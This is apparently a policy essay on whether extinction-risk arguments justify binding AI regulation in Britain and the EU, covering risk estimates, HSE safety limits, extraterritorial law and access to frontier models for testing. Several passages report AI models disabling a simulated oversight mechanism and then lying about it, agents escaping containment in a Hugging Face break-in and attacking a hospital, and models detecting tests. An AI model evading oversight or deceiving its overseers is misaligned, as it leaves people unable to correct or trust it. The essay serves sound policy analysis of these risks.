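Cyber attacks explain the legal changes of late 2026 better than extinction-risk arguments do. The UK government proposed its clause on AI agents three months after the break-in at Hugging Face. It had earlier rejected stronger proposals from people who warned of extinction. It might well have written a similar clause after that summer's attacks even if it had never heard those warnings.

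Burnham's plan for an international agreement is harder to explain by concern about hacking alone. He said that AISI's letter and conversations with the heads of AI companies had convinced him that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, which is close to the campaigners' account of how a catastrophe could begin. 10 Downing Street listed human control first among his principles. The planned agreement is also the part of his response that places no legal duty on any developer.

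## Does extinction risk justify binding law?

If AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, it would be far more dangerous than anything British safety regulators normally allow, and strict laws would be easy to justify. Some leading researchers consider that figure reasonable. But nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk, and more sceptical assumptions can produce a figure a thousand times lower. Testing and incident reporting are worth requiring at either figure, partly because they also help against cyber attacks and biological weapons. The case for a permanent ban on superintelligence depends much more on the higher figure.

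### The argument in five premises

The argument from extinction risk to binding law has five premises:

1. Companies may soon build AI systems far more capable than people.
2. People may be unable to control those systems.
3. Loss of control could lead to human extinction.
4. Companies will not take enough care unless the law requires it.
5. Law can lower the risk at an acceptable cost.

Much of this argument is easy to accept because "may" and "could" apply to a one-in-a-million chance as well as a 50% chance. Whether the argument justifies a law, and which law, depends on how likely each step is.

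### Could companies build such systems soon?

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 about when machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people. In 2016 the researchers gave a 50% chance of this by 2061. In the latest survey, from December 2024 but published in September 2026, they gave the same chance by 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date was 2098. The two questions are about similar outcomes, so the 56-year gap suggests that many researchers have no settled view.

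Forecasts about specific tasks are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the median expert gave a 50% chance that by 2030 an AI model would succeed at 80% of software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. Superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions, expected this in 2028. Such a model could do a day of a programmer's work but would still be far from outperforming people at everything.

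The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, concludes that AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically. Governments therefore have good reason to prepare for very capable systems, but not to treat their arrival as certain.

### Could people lose control of them?

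Bengio and colleagues use a narrow definition of loss of control, in which regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. For this to happen, AI systems would need the ability to undermine human control and a tendency to use that ability. They would also need access to important infrastructure, such as a power grid or cloud computing.

A system can develop an unwanted tendency by accident. In one experiment described by Bengio and colleagues, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. It had learned to reach a place instead of collecting a coin, but both goals had led to the same behaviour during training.

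Experiments on newer models have found behaviour closer to what campaigners fear. When researchers told models to achieve a goal "at all costs", some disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about what they had done, although the instruction encouraged this. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues concluded that AI systems did not consistently show such abilities in actual use and could not work alone for long enough to cause a lasting loss of control.

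The break-in at Hugging Face five months later weakens that reassurance, because OpenAI's agents got past real barriers. But people regained control, so the incident does not meet the narrow definition. A review from October, *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), checked whether existing studies measure what they claim to and whether their results apply outside the laboratory. It found only weak support for loss-of-control scenarios, but attributed this to immature testing methods and warned against concluding that the risk is low.

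People could also give up control gradually, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition of loss of control. David Krueger, who runs a non-profit on AI risks, told the Los Angeles Times in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) that people already delegate life-or-death decisions in war to AI. This kind of dependence is easier to imagine than a sudden takeover, but governments would have more time to notice and reverse it.

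### Would losing control lead to extinction?

This premise has the least evidence. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research helped make modern AI possible, suggested that AI could design viruses, carry out devastating cyber attacks or cause chaos by talking to people, according to IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, thinks that a much smarter system could trick someone into making and releasing a deadly virus.

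Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning with a doctorate in microbiology, doubts this would be so easy. In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, he says that biological parts must come together in the right order and at the right temperature, and that one mistake can ruin the result. A virus that worked would still have to reach 8.3 billion people, including those on remote islands and those who isolated themselves once others began to die.

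Supporters of the argument can reply that a system far more intelligent than people could find methods nobody has thought of, and could try again if one failed. This is possible but difficult to test. For this reason, Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, objects that scientific claims need to be falsifiable.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) notes that even a permanent loss of control would not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, and that one possible outcome is the complete marginalisation of humanity, in which people might survive but have no say over their future. Such an outcome would be an excellent reason to legislate, but campaigners who describe every loss of control as an extinction threat overstate the evidence.

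### Would companies take enough care without a law?

Companies already take some precautions. Twelve of them published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, and several added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help beginners make biological weapons. OpenAI paused some of its development after the Hugging Face break-in.

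A company bears only part of the harm it might cause. Suppose a developer worth €2 billion could delay a release at a cost of €50 million, and the delay would reduce the chance of a €100 billion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. For society, the delay is worth 0.001 × €100 billion = €100 million, twice what it costs. But the company cannot lose more than the €2 billion it is worth, so the delay is worth only €2 million to its owners. If the company cared only about profit, it would release the model without delay because waiting would cost more than its owners would gain.

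Competition adds to this pressure, because a company that waits may lose customers to rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes companies asking for outside help to slow down. The premise is therefore well supported, even though some companies are more careful than the law requires.

### Could a law reduce the risk?

The AI Act's rules on models are too new for anyone to measure their effect on serious accidents. The best available evidence is expert judgement. In late 2025, 272 experts assessed 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They gave 18 of the risks more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, within five years. With practical safeguards in place, only five risks stayed above 10%. The experts expect safeguards to help a great deal, but those five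 risks include dangerous AI capabilities as well as weapons and cyber attacks.

Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which a government that acts too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while one that waits for proof may leave people unprotected. How well a law works will also depend on how many developers there are to supervise. CFR, an American foreign policy think tank, found that 46% of experts expected a few actors to control frontier AI in 2035, while 54% expected dozens of states and other groups to be able to develop it. If the 54% are right, duties on a handful of companies will become less effective.

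### Where the probabilities come from

One way to estimate the chance of extinction is to multiply the chances of the steps leading to it. Suppose a worried researcher sees a 50% chance that companies build such systems within ten years, a 40% chance that people then lose control of them for good, and a 50% chance that this kills everyone. The overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 10%. A sceptic who puts the same steps at 10%, 10% and 1% gets 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.01%.

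Most of the thousandfold difference comes from the last step, where the two differ by a factor of 50 and there is the least evidence to settle the disagreement. The method can also mislead, because a calculation that follows only one path to extinction leaves out the others.

Survey respondents usually give a single number without explaining how they reached it. In 2023 AI Impacts asked researchers for the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). In the December 2024 survey the median was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The means are higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high answers.

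These figures depend on who answers and what the survey asks. The audience at the Harvard event studied in the 2026 paper gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a similar question, probably because worried people were more likely to attend. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart found that between 38% and 51% of researchers in the 2023 survey gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the wording.

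Only about 10% of the 19,874 researchers AI Impacts contacted in 2024 replied, and they may have been more or less worried than those who did not. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticised the 2023 survey, while AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that misunderstandings have led people to underrate the method. Even a perfectly representative sample would measure only what researchers believe about the risk.

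Individual estimates vary more. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Hinton told the BBC that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it".

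*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that 241 AI models answered about 10% when asked the AI Impacts question. Models learn from what people write, so their answers probably repeat human opinion and add little independent evidence.

The Forecasting Research Institute tries to improve on opinion by recording specific predictions and checking them later, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. This can show who is good at predicting next year's models, but not who is right about extinction, because nobody would be alive to check the predictions if it happened.

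### How the risk compares with British safety limits

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) explains how the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, decides which risks are acceptable. It sets a limit of a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year for a member of the public who has a risk imposed on them "in the wider interest of society". HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million per year as broadly acceptable. Between the two, whoever creates the risk must reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable.

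A 10% chance over ten years is about 1% a year, and the lower estimates convert in the same way:

| Chance of extinction over ten years | Approximate chance per year | Compared with HSE's limits |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100 | 100 times the upper limit |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 10 times the upper limit |
| 0.1% | 1 in 10,000 | At the upper limit |
| 0.01% | 1 in 100,000 | A tenth of the upper limit |
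| 0.001% | 1 in a million | Where "broadly acceptable" begins |

The worried researcher's estimate is far above the upper limit. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major industrial hazards, requires action on such a risk "almost irrespective of cost". The sceptic's estimate is below the upper limit. The result of this test depends on whether the chance over ten years is more than 0.1%, which current evidence cannot settle.

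The researchers' median estimate of 10% does not settle the matter either, because the survey question set no deadline and also covered disempowerment. Spread over a century, 10% is about 1 in 1,000 a year, which is ten times the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 rather than 100 times.

Even the sceptic's figure supports some regulation. The UK government's *Managing risks to the public: appraisal guidance* recommends comparing the cost of a safety measure with the harm it prevents. In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million. At that value, a 1 in 100,000 annual chance of extinction is an expected loss of £690 million a year for a British population of 69 million (69 million × £1 million ÷ 100,000). A law that reduced the risk by a tenth would be worth £69 million a year, enough to justify a lot of testing but not closing down an industry.

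The comparison is seriously limited because HSE's figure concerns the danger to one person, such as someone living near a chemical works, whereas extinction would kill everyone and leave no future generations. HSE has a separate limit of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident at a major industrial site that kills 50 people or more. If that limit fell in proportion as the number of deaths rose, an accident that killed all 8.3 billion people alive would have to be rarer than about 1 in 800 billion a year, a level of safety that nobody could prove for any new technology.

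HSE also describes its limits as guidelines and bases them on long experience of industrial accidents, and there is no comparable record for AI. Even engineers who work with such accidents disagree about the limits. *Risk tolerability targets; misconceived, misunderstood and misapplied*, by Stanley, Nicholls and colleagues, criticises how industry uses them. The numbers are therefore more useful for showing how much the answer depends on the estimate than for deciding whether AI is acceptable.

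### Which law would the argument support?

HSE's options range from giving people information to licensing to a ban. Lawmakers have a similar range of options for AI, and the justification for each depends on a different part of the argument.

| Measure | Premise it depends on most | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of risks and incidents | Companies will not take enough care unaided | Companies know things that regulators don't |
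| Compulsory testing | Companies will not take enough care unaided | Tests can find dangerous abilities or behaviour |
| Approval before release | Law can lower the risk at an acceptable cost | The main danger begins at release, and officials can recognise it |
| A pause in development | Far more capable systems may arrive soon | Researchers can use the time to improve control |
| A permanent ban | People may be unable to control such systems | No reliable method of control is likely, and failure would be extreme |

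A disclosure requirement depends on the fewest assumptions about extinction risk, because regulators need to know if the risk is high and the information will help to show if it is low. A testing requirement is almost as easy to defend, although the results can be unreliable if a model detects that it is being tested.

The extinction argument gives only limited support to requiring approval before release. If a system could escape during training or internal tests, officials who examined it just before release would be too late. Someone who accepts all five premises should therefore want rules on development, including secure test environments and a power to stop dangerous experiments.

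A pause makes sense if dangerous systems are close and safety research needs time to catch up. Researchers disagree about how fast development should go. In the survey of December 2024, 34% were most optimistic about faster global development over the next five years, 34% about slower and 29% about the current pace. A survey reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) found that more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have changed after the summer's incidents, or the two surveys may have reached different people.

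Miotti's preference for a ban over a slowdown makes sense if control will never be possible. If researchers could solve the control problem in 15 years, a ban that lasted until they did would give the same protection without permanently giving up the benefits.

HSE considers a ban when a risk is so high and so hard to control that no measure would work reliably, or when HSE cannot allay public concern. British law has banned the cancer-causing chemical 2-naphthylamine since 1967 because exposure is very difficult to control. Regulators knew from experience how dangerous the chemical was, and manufacturers had alternatives. Supporters of a ban on superintelligence can point out that ordinary AI is an alternative too, but they have no comparable evidence that controlling superintelligence is impossible.

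### Objections to the argument

Critics such as Khlaaf argue that lawmakers should not act on probabilities nobody can test. This is a good objection to laws that need a precise figure, but uncertainty does not make the risk zero. When a hazard is poorly understood, HSE constructs credible scenarios and plans for them, and it does not treat an absence of evidence as proof of safety. Britain has also regulated dangers with a low historical death rate. After four young people died canoeing in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government introduced licences for companies that run certain adventure activities.

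Other critics want lawmakers to deal with present harms first. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of more than 4,000 researchers. When asked "What worries you most about AI?" (the wording given in Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*), only 3% named existential risk, according to Portfolio. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% said that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

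These results are a strong reason not to focus on extinction alone. They do not show that researchers dismiss the risk of extinction, since a person can worry most about deepfakes and still think a 10% chance of disaster justifies a law.

A third complaint is that regulation favours large companies over smaller rivals. A pause could help the large companies even more, by stopping competitors from catching up. This concern is a good reason to start with disclosure, which costs little, but a weaker reason to dismiss the warnings as marketing. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that many of the experts who signed the 2023 extinction statement are independent of the industry.

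Strict law could also delay useful work. AIPI's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) summarises the argument that premature rules would give up AI's benefits and help China, and the reply that the abilities now speeding up drug discovery also make biological attacks easier. Suppose a one-year pause delayed medicines that would have saved 100,000 lives. With 8.3 billion people alive, the pause would, on average, prevent more deaths than it caused if it reduced the chance of extinction by more than about 0.0012 percentage points.

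That is a very small reduction, so a pause looks worthwhile even to many sceptics, but the calculation assumes that a pause would reduce the risk at all. If development moved to less careful companies, the pause would cause 100,000 deaths and increase the risk. Lawmakers could use the same arithmetic to justify almost any restriction by citing a tiny chance of extinction, so they should also ask for evidence that a measure would work.

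### The case for regulation without extinction

Cyber attacks would be a reason to regulate even if Parliament decided that AI could never cause extinction. Burnham told MPs that AI-assisted attacks had risen, which is one sign of the danger. However, according to IBTimes UK, he gave no breakdown of the reports, and investigators have not established who attacked the Department for Work and Pensions. Tests for hacking ability, fast incident reports and limits on who can use the most dangerous functions would help. A general ban would not suit this threat, because defenders need capable models to find flaws before criminals do.

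The risk of biological weapons supports stricter rules, since an outbreak can spread long after a company has withdrawn the model that helped to cause it. The practical obstacles Xing describes make such an attack less likely, but an attacker could kill thousands without overcoming all of them. Companies have already found that they cannot rule out their models helping beginners make such weapons. This risk justifies compulsory testing and, for open-weight models with strong biological capabilities, approval before release.

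The 272 experts put the chance of a catastrophe from weapons and cyber attacks within five years above 10%, even with safeguards. That is about 2% a year, or 100 times HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. The comparison is rough, because the experts' definition of catastrophe includes purely financial losses and HSE's limit applies to a single industrial site. But even if the experts overestimated the risk tenfold, it would still be well above that limit.

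Loss of control that falls short of extinction still justifies rules inside the laboratory, including tests of the barriers that contain AI agents and quick reports of any escape. According to *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), California's law on frontier AI already includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers must identify, respond to and report. A company can meet that duty without estimating the chance of extinction.

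Together, these dangers support most of what the Commons committee recommended, including independent testing and a power to halt an unsafe model. They could also support a temporary pause if a new generation of models made biological attacks much easier. They do not support a permanent ban on superintelligence, because a government can respond to each of them with narrower measures and correct its mistakes afterwards. Only an irreversible danger, such as extinction or a permanent loss of control that people survived, could justify that ban.

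## Can British and European law bind companies based elsewhere?

A government can bind a foreign company that wants customers, staff or computers on its territory. The EU's AI Act already binds American and Chinese developers that sell their models in the EU, and a British law could do the same for those that sell in the UK. The EU and the UK have much less power over a model that a company builds and uses only in its own laboratories abroad, although people could lose control of such a model before anyone in Europe knew it existed.

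### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

Article 2 applies the Act to any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company has its headquarters or trained the model. Since Britain is outside the EU, the 90-person company in Leeds is a foreign provider, and once it sells its model in the EU it has the same duties as a rival in Berlin.

Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint an *authorised representative* in the EU before putting a model on the market there. The representative keeps the model's documentation and answers the AI Office's questions. A representative with reason to think the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. This gives officials a contact in Europe, but Article 101 allows fines only against the provider. A company with no European assets might refuse to pay, and the Commission would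 then have to rely on its power to take the model off the market.

Some developers reach Europe only through other companies. Suppose an American company licenses its model to a Dutch firm, which builds it into accounting software. The American company remains responsible for the model unless it has explicitly excluded the EU market, according to the marketing news site PPC Land. If it has, the Dutch firm takes on the duties, though it may know little about the model.

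### Four ways a British law could apply

Parliament could connect a law on frontier models to Britain in several ways, and each would miss some developers.

| Link to Britain | Whom the law would reach | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sale to British customers | Any developer that sells access to its models in Britain | A company that keeps its model to itself |
| Operations in Britain | Google DeepMind in London, and foreign companies' British offices | Research in the same companies' offices abroad |
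| British data centres | Anyone who trains or runs a model on chips in Britain | Anyone who rents chips elsewhere |
| Harmful effects in Britain | A foreign developer whose agent attacks a British hospital | In practice, a company with no British assets or customers |

*International Governance through Domestic Law in the Forthcoming UK Frontier AI Bill* (Caputo, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) recommends the last of these as a backstop. The proposed clause would cover companies whose systems could have "substantial and foreseeable harmful effects" on the UK. For everyday supervision, the paper recommends that Britain rely on credible assurances from foreign regulators. The clause would suit the case of the Californian agent that broke into a hospital in Sheffield, because the developer had sold nothing to the hospital. After the incidents of summer 2026, a developer would also struggle to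 argue that an escape was unforeseeable.

Claiming authority over a foreign company is easier than exercising it. In 2022 the Information Commissioner fined Clearview AI, an American facial recognition company with no British office, about £7.5 million. A tribunal overturned the fine, ruling that British law did not apply, and the regulator only won its appeal on that point in October 2025. The same month Ofcom, the communications regulator, fined the American website 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. 4chan had already sued Ofcom in an American court.

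British law can more easily bind the leading AI developers because they have offices and paying customers in Britain. A law that applied to companies selling in Britain would therefore cover most of those Labour had in mind, leaving the effects clause for emergencies. Data centres currently give Britain less influence, though The Week reports that the journalist Tom Ough argues a massive expansion would help to change that.

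### Models that stay inside a company abroad

AI companies use their best models internally before releasing them. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before its release, and METR, a research group that tests AI systems, found in early 2026 that companies' internal models were on average about two months ahead of public ones. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary by Pistillo (2025), includes both figures. Pistillo worries most about companies using a model for AI research, where it helps to design, train or improve its successors.

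If a company plans to sell a model in the EU, its duties under Article 55 and the Code of Practice start during development. Lawyers disagree about whether those duties apply to a model the company never intends to sell.

Pistillo's best argument for applying the Act is that companies use these models as parts of AI systems. Staff can do little with a bare model, so engineers build it into a system that can, for example, write and run code. The Act covers AI systems that a provider puts into service for its "own use in the Union". Under Recital 97, when a provider builds its own model into such a system, the model counts as placed on the market. On this reading, a company in California that gave its Dublin engineers an internal coding agent would take on the Act's duties for the model behind it.

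The same recital contains the best argument against this reading. It excludes models used for "purely internal processes" that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. The law firm AKD, in *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, presents this exclusion as the rule, while Pistillo mentions it only in a footnote. Recitals can help interpret the Act's articles but cannot override them, so Recital 97 alone cannot settle the question.

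Much then depends on what "essential" means. A model that designs and tests a company's next product could well be essential to what the company sells, unlike one that sorts holiday requests. The European Commission accepts that its rules cover essential internal processes, which supports applying the Act to automated AI research, but it has not decided this in a published case.

Two exemptions could still take the model out of the Act. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a company puts a model into service or on the market. Article 2(6) exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. Pistillo borrows from EU chemicals law to separate science from product development by the scale and purpose of the work. Training a small model to deceive people, so that researchers can study deception, would probably qualify as science, but using a model to make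 the company's chips more efficient would not. He accepts that the boundary is blurred, since a scientific result can end up in a product a year later.

Even a broad reading needs some connection with the EU. Suppose a Californian company runs 1,000 agents to design its next model:

- If engineers in Dublin use the agents, the case for applying the Act is fairly strong.
- If the agents work only for staff in California but engineers in Dublin use the results, the Act may cover the system because its output is used in the EU. It is less clear that the duties on models follow.
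- If nobody in the EU uses the agents or their results before the new model goes on sale, the agents are probably outside the Act.

In the last case, the AI Office might not learn about the agents until the new model reaches the market. The Code requires signatories to describe how they plan to use other AI models to develop a product further, but a company that has not signed does not have to follow that format.

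This gap matters for loss of control because the danger can arise before a product exists, as it did in the Hugging Face break-in. An internal agent could also pass a hidden flaw to its successor, and the company might discover the flaw only after selling the successor to millions of people.

California's law on frontier AI is clearer. Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, points out that the law requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the "internal use" of their models. British and European lawmakers could go further by requiring developers that sell in the UK or the EU to report on their most capable internal models, wherever they keep them. This would not apply to companies that sold nothing in Europe, but it would cover the largest developers without requiring inspectors to enter laboratories in California.

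### Do strict rules drive developers away?

Companies have often delayed AI products in Europe, and occasionally withheld them.

| Product | What happened | Main legal issue |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | Unavailable for four weeks | Data protection |
| Google's Bard, 2023 | Reached the EU almost four months after Britain | Data protection |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | Reached the EU five months after its American launch in October 2024 | Competition law |
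| OpenAI's Sora video generator | Reached Britain and the EU almost three months after its American launch in December 2024 | Unclear |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models, 2024 | Licence excluded companies and residents in the EU | Mainly data protection |

These cases show that EU rules can make customers wait for products and, in Meta's case, go without one. But all five happened before the AI Act's duties on models began to apply, so they are weak evidence about safety rules. The Italian case also shows that a regulator can influence a company's behaviour. Italy's data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, and OpenAI restored ChatGPT after adding privacy information and an age check.

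Companies have been less likely to carry out threats to leave than to delay releases. In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. Two days later he said the company had no plans to leave, and it has since signed the whole Code.

The best figures come from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which found that 7% of releases were delayed or withheld in the UK and 11% in the EU. Britain has no law on frontier models, so its 7% must have other causes. The AI Act could explain part of the EU's higher rate, but so could privacy and competition law. Even in the EU, 89% of releases were neither delayed nor withheld.

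There is less evidence on whether laboratories move to avoid regulation. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco since California's law took effect in January 2026, although they have many other reasons to stay. Whether a law drives companies away should depend more on its design than on its strictness. A company gains nothing by moving its researchers if its duties depend on where it sells the model, but it could escape the bill to ban superintelligence by doing the prohibited work abroad.

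### American pressure on the EU

The US government objects to several of the EU's digital laws. After the Commission announced its fine against Google in July 2026, Donald Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price", according to Soares.

Such threats sometimes work. In June 2025 Canada dropped a tax on large technology companies two days after Trump broke off trade talks over it. The EU has more economic weight and has been harder to pressure. It announced the Google fine despite earlier threats, and the Digital Omnibus left the duties on frontier models in place. The Commission has not yet opened a formal case against an American AI developer. American pressure could explain that, but the Commission's limited staff and the legal doubts about models in testing could explain it equally well.

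### How AISI lost and regained access

The US government also controls the early access to American models that Britain needs. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department gave national security as its reason for ordering Anthropic to block foreign users from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company's two strongest models (Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*). Some access had returned by September, when the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Mythos 5. The order is a useful comparison for anyone worried about European rules, because it was an American decision that kept frontier models from foreign customers.

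Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving AISI access to it. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne that no organisation outside the United States had access to the model. It is unclear whether Anthropic alone decided to restrict access. AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, so it had not lost access to all American models.

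Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until American officials had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI declined to comment. An American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. That is hard to reconcile with the Astra test unless US officials had already reviewed that model.

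The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had reversed the decision (*US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says*, 2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that ministers had never confirmed a wider loss of access. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the administration had blocked all testing bodies outside the United States, but that claim is too broad because the EU agency had access. The evidence best supports an interruption of a few weeks that affected some new models.

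Narayan said a recent summit with King Charles helped restore access, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he said a country using someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

A British law could have changed the companies' incentives without overruling the US government. If Parliament had made AISI's tests a condition of sale, OpenAI could have obeyed both governments by waiting for the American review, giving AISI the model and releasing it in Britain a few weeks late. But if the US government had refused permission, Britain would have had to give up either the tests or the model. The UK produces only about 3% of the world's GDP, compared with about a sixth for the EU, so losing British customers would hurt a developer less than losing European ones.

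### The Manchester Compact

Andy Burnham hopes to avoid such conflicts by getting governments to agree on the same rules. At the United Nations in September, he cited the 2008 financial crisis as an example. In response to that crisis, the G20 formed small working groups and agreed on principles for each country to implement, according to ABC Color's *Burnham anuncia una alianza de IA con EEUU* (2026).

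His four guardrails, as published by 10 Downing Street, are still too general to enforce:

| Guardrail | What an enforceable version would need |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong | A test of whether people can stop a system, and rules on AI that improves itself |
| Developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly | A shared definition of an incident and a deadline for reports |
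| Independent experts check how developers manage risks | A legal right of access, including to models inside the company |
| AI is a force for good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Controls on who may use dangerous functions |

A statement by G20 leaders would not be legally binding. Governments could write a treaty instead, but in the United States a formal treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In Britain, a treaty cannot place duties on companies until Parliament puts those duties into domestic law. The bill to ban superintelligence would oblige ministers to seek a worldwide ban, which would have to go through the same steps.

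Burnham's own example depended on national law. After the 2008 financial crisis, regulators agreed on Basel III, a set of standards for how much capital banks should hold. The standards had no legal force in a country until that country adopted them. Britain later postponed the last part to 2027, partly to see what the United States would do. A Manchester Compact on the same model would need a British Act or regulations, and might face a similar delay.

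Countries would also need a way to check on one another. They could agree to keep a model off their markets if its developer refused inspection, which would put pressure even on companies in countries that had not joined. Infosecurity Magazine reports that Narayan wants Britain to develop *AI verification*, technology for checking that AI systems follow agreed rules. The field is still new, so negotiators cannot assume that reliable tools will exist by November 2027.

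American and Chinese support for worldwide regulation is uncertain. Trump dismissed the idea as a "globalist scheme", according to Business Standard. Hornung reports in *Burnham: Putin not invited to next year's G20 in Manchester* that Burnham told The Economist that getting the United States and China to agree on supervising AI "feels challenging". Incident reporting may be the easiest place to start, because Trump's AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models.

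### Legislate first or wait?

Caputo and colleagues argue that a good British law would help shape international rules. They describe a "London Effect", in which a company that improved its tests in order to sell in Britain might use the same tests everywhere. The argument was stronger in December 2024, when they saw relatively few competing rules. Developers now design their procedures around the EU's Code, which Britain is unlikely to displace.

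However, a British law would cost less because the EU acted first. Companies that have signed the Code already write safety frameworks, Model Reports and incident reports for the AI Office. Parliament could require them to send the same documents to AISI at little extra cost. British users may already benefit from tests that companies run for the EU, but British officials have no right to see the results.

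Those who would wait can point to American retaliation and Britain's small market. They can also argue that under a shared system, one trusted regulator could test a model for several countries. Caputo and colleagues want such a system too, but it depends on regulators being free to share what they find. In June 2026 White House officials told the American testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to stop publishing its assessments while they implemented a new executive order (Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*). Britain therefore needs its own right to information, even if it usually accepts other countries' tests.

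A limit on how far AI may improve itself needs international agreement, because companies could move that research abroad if Britain acted alone. Duties to report incidents and share test results depend far less on what other countries do. Parliament could pass these duties without waiting for the Manchester summit, and let ministers update the details if governments reach an agreement there.
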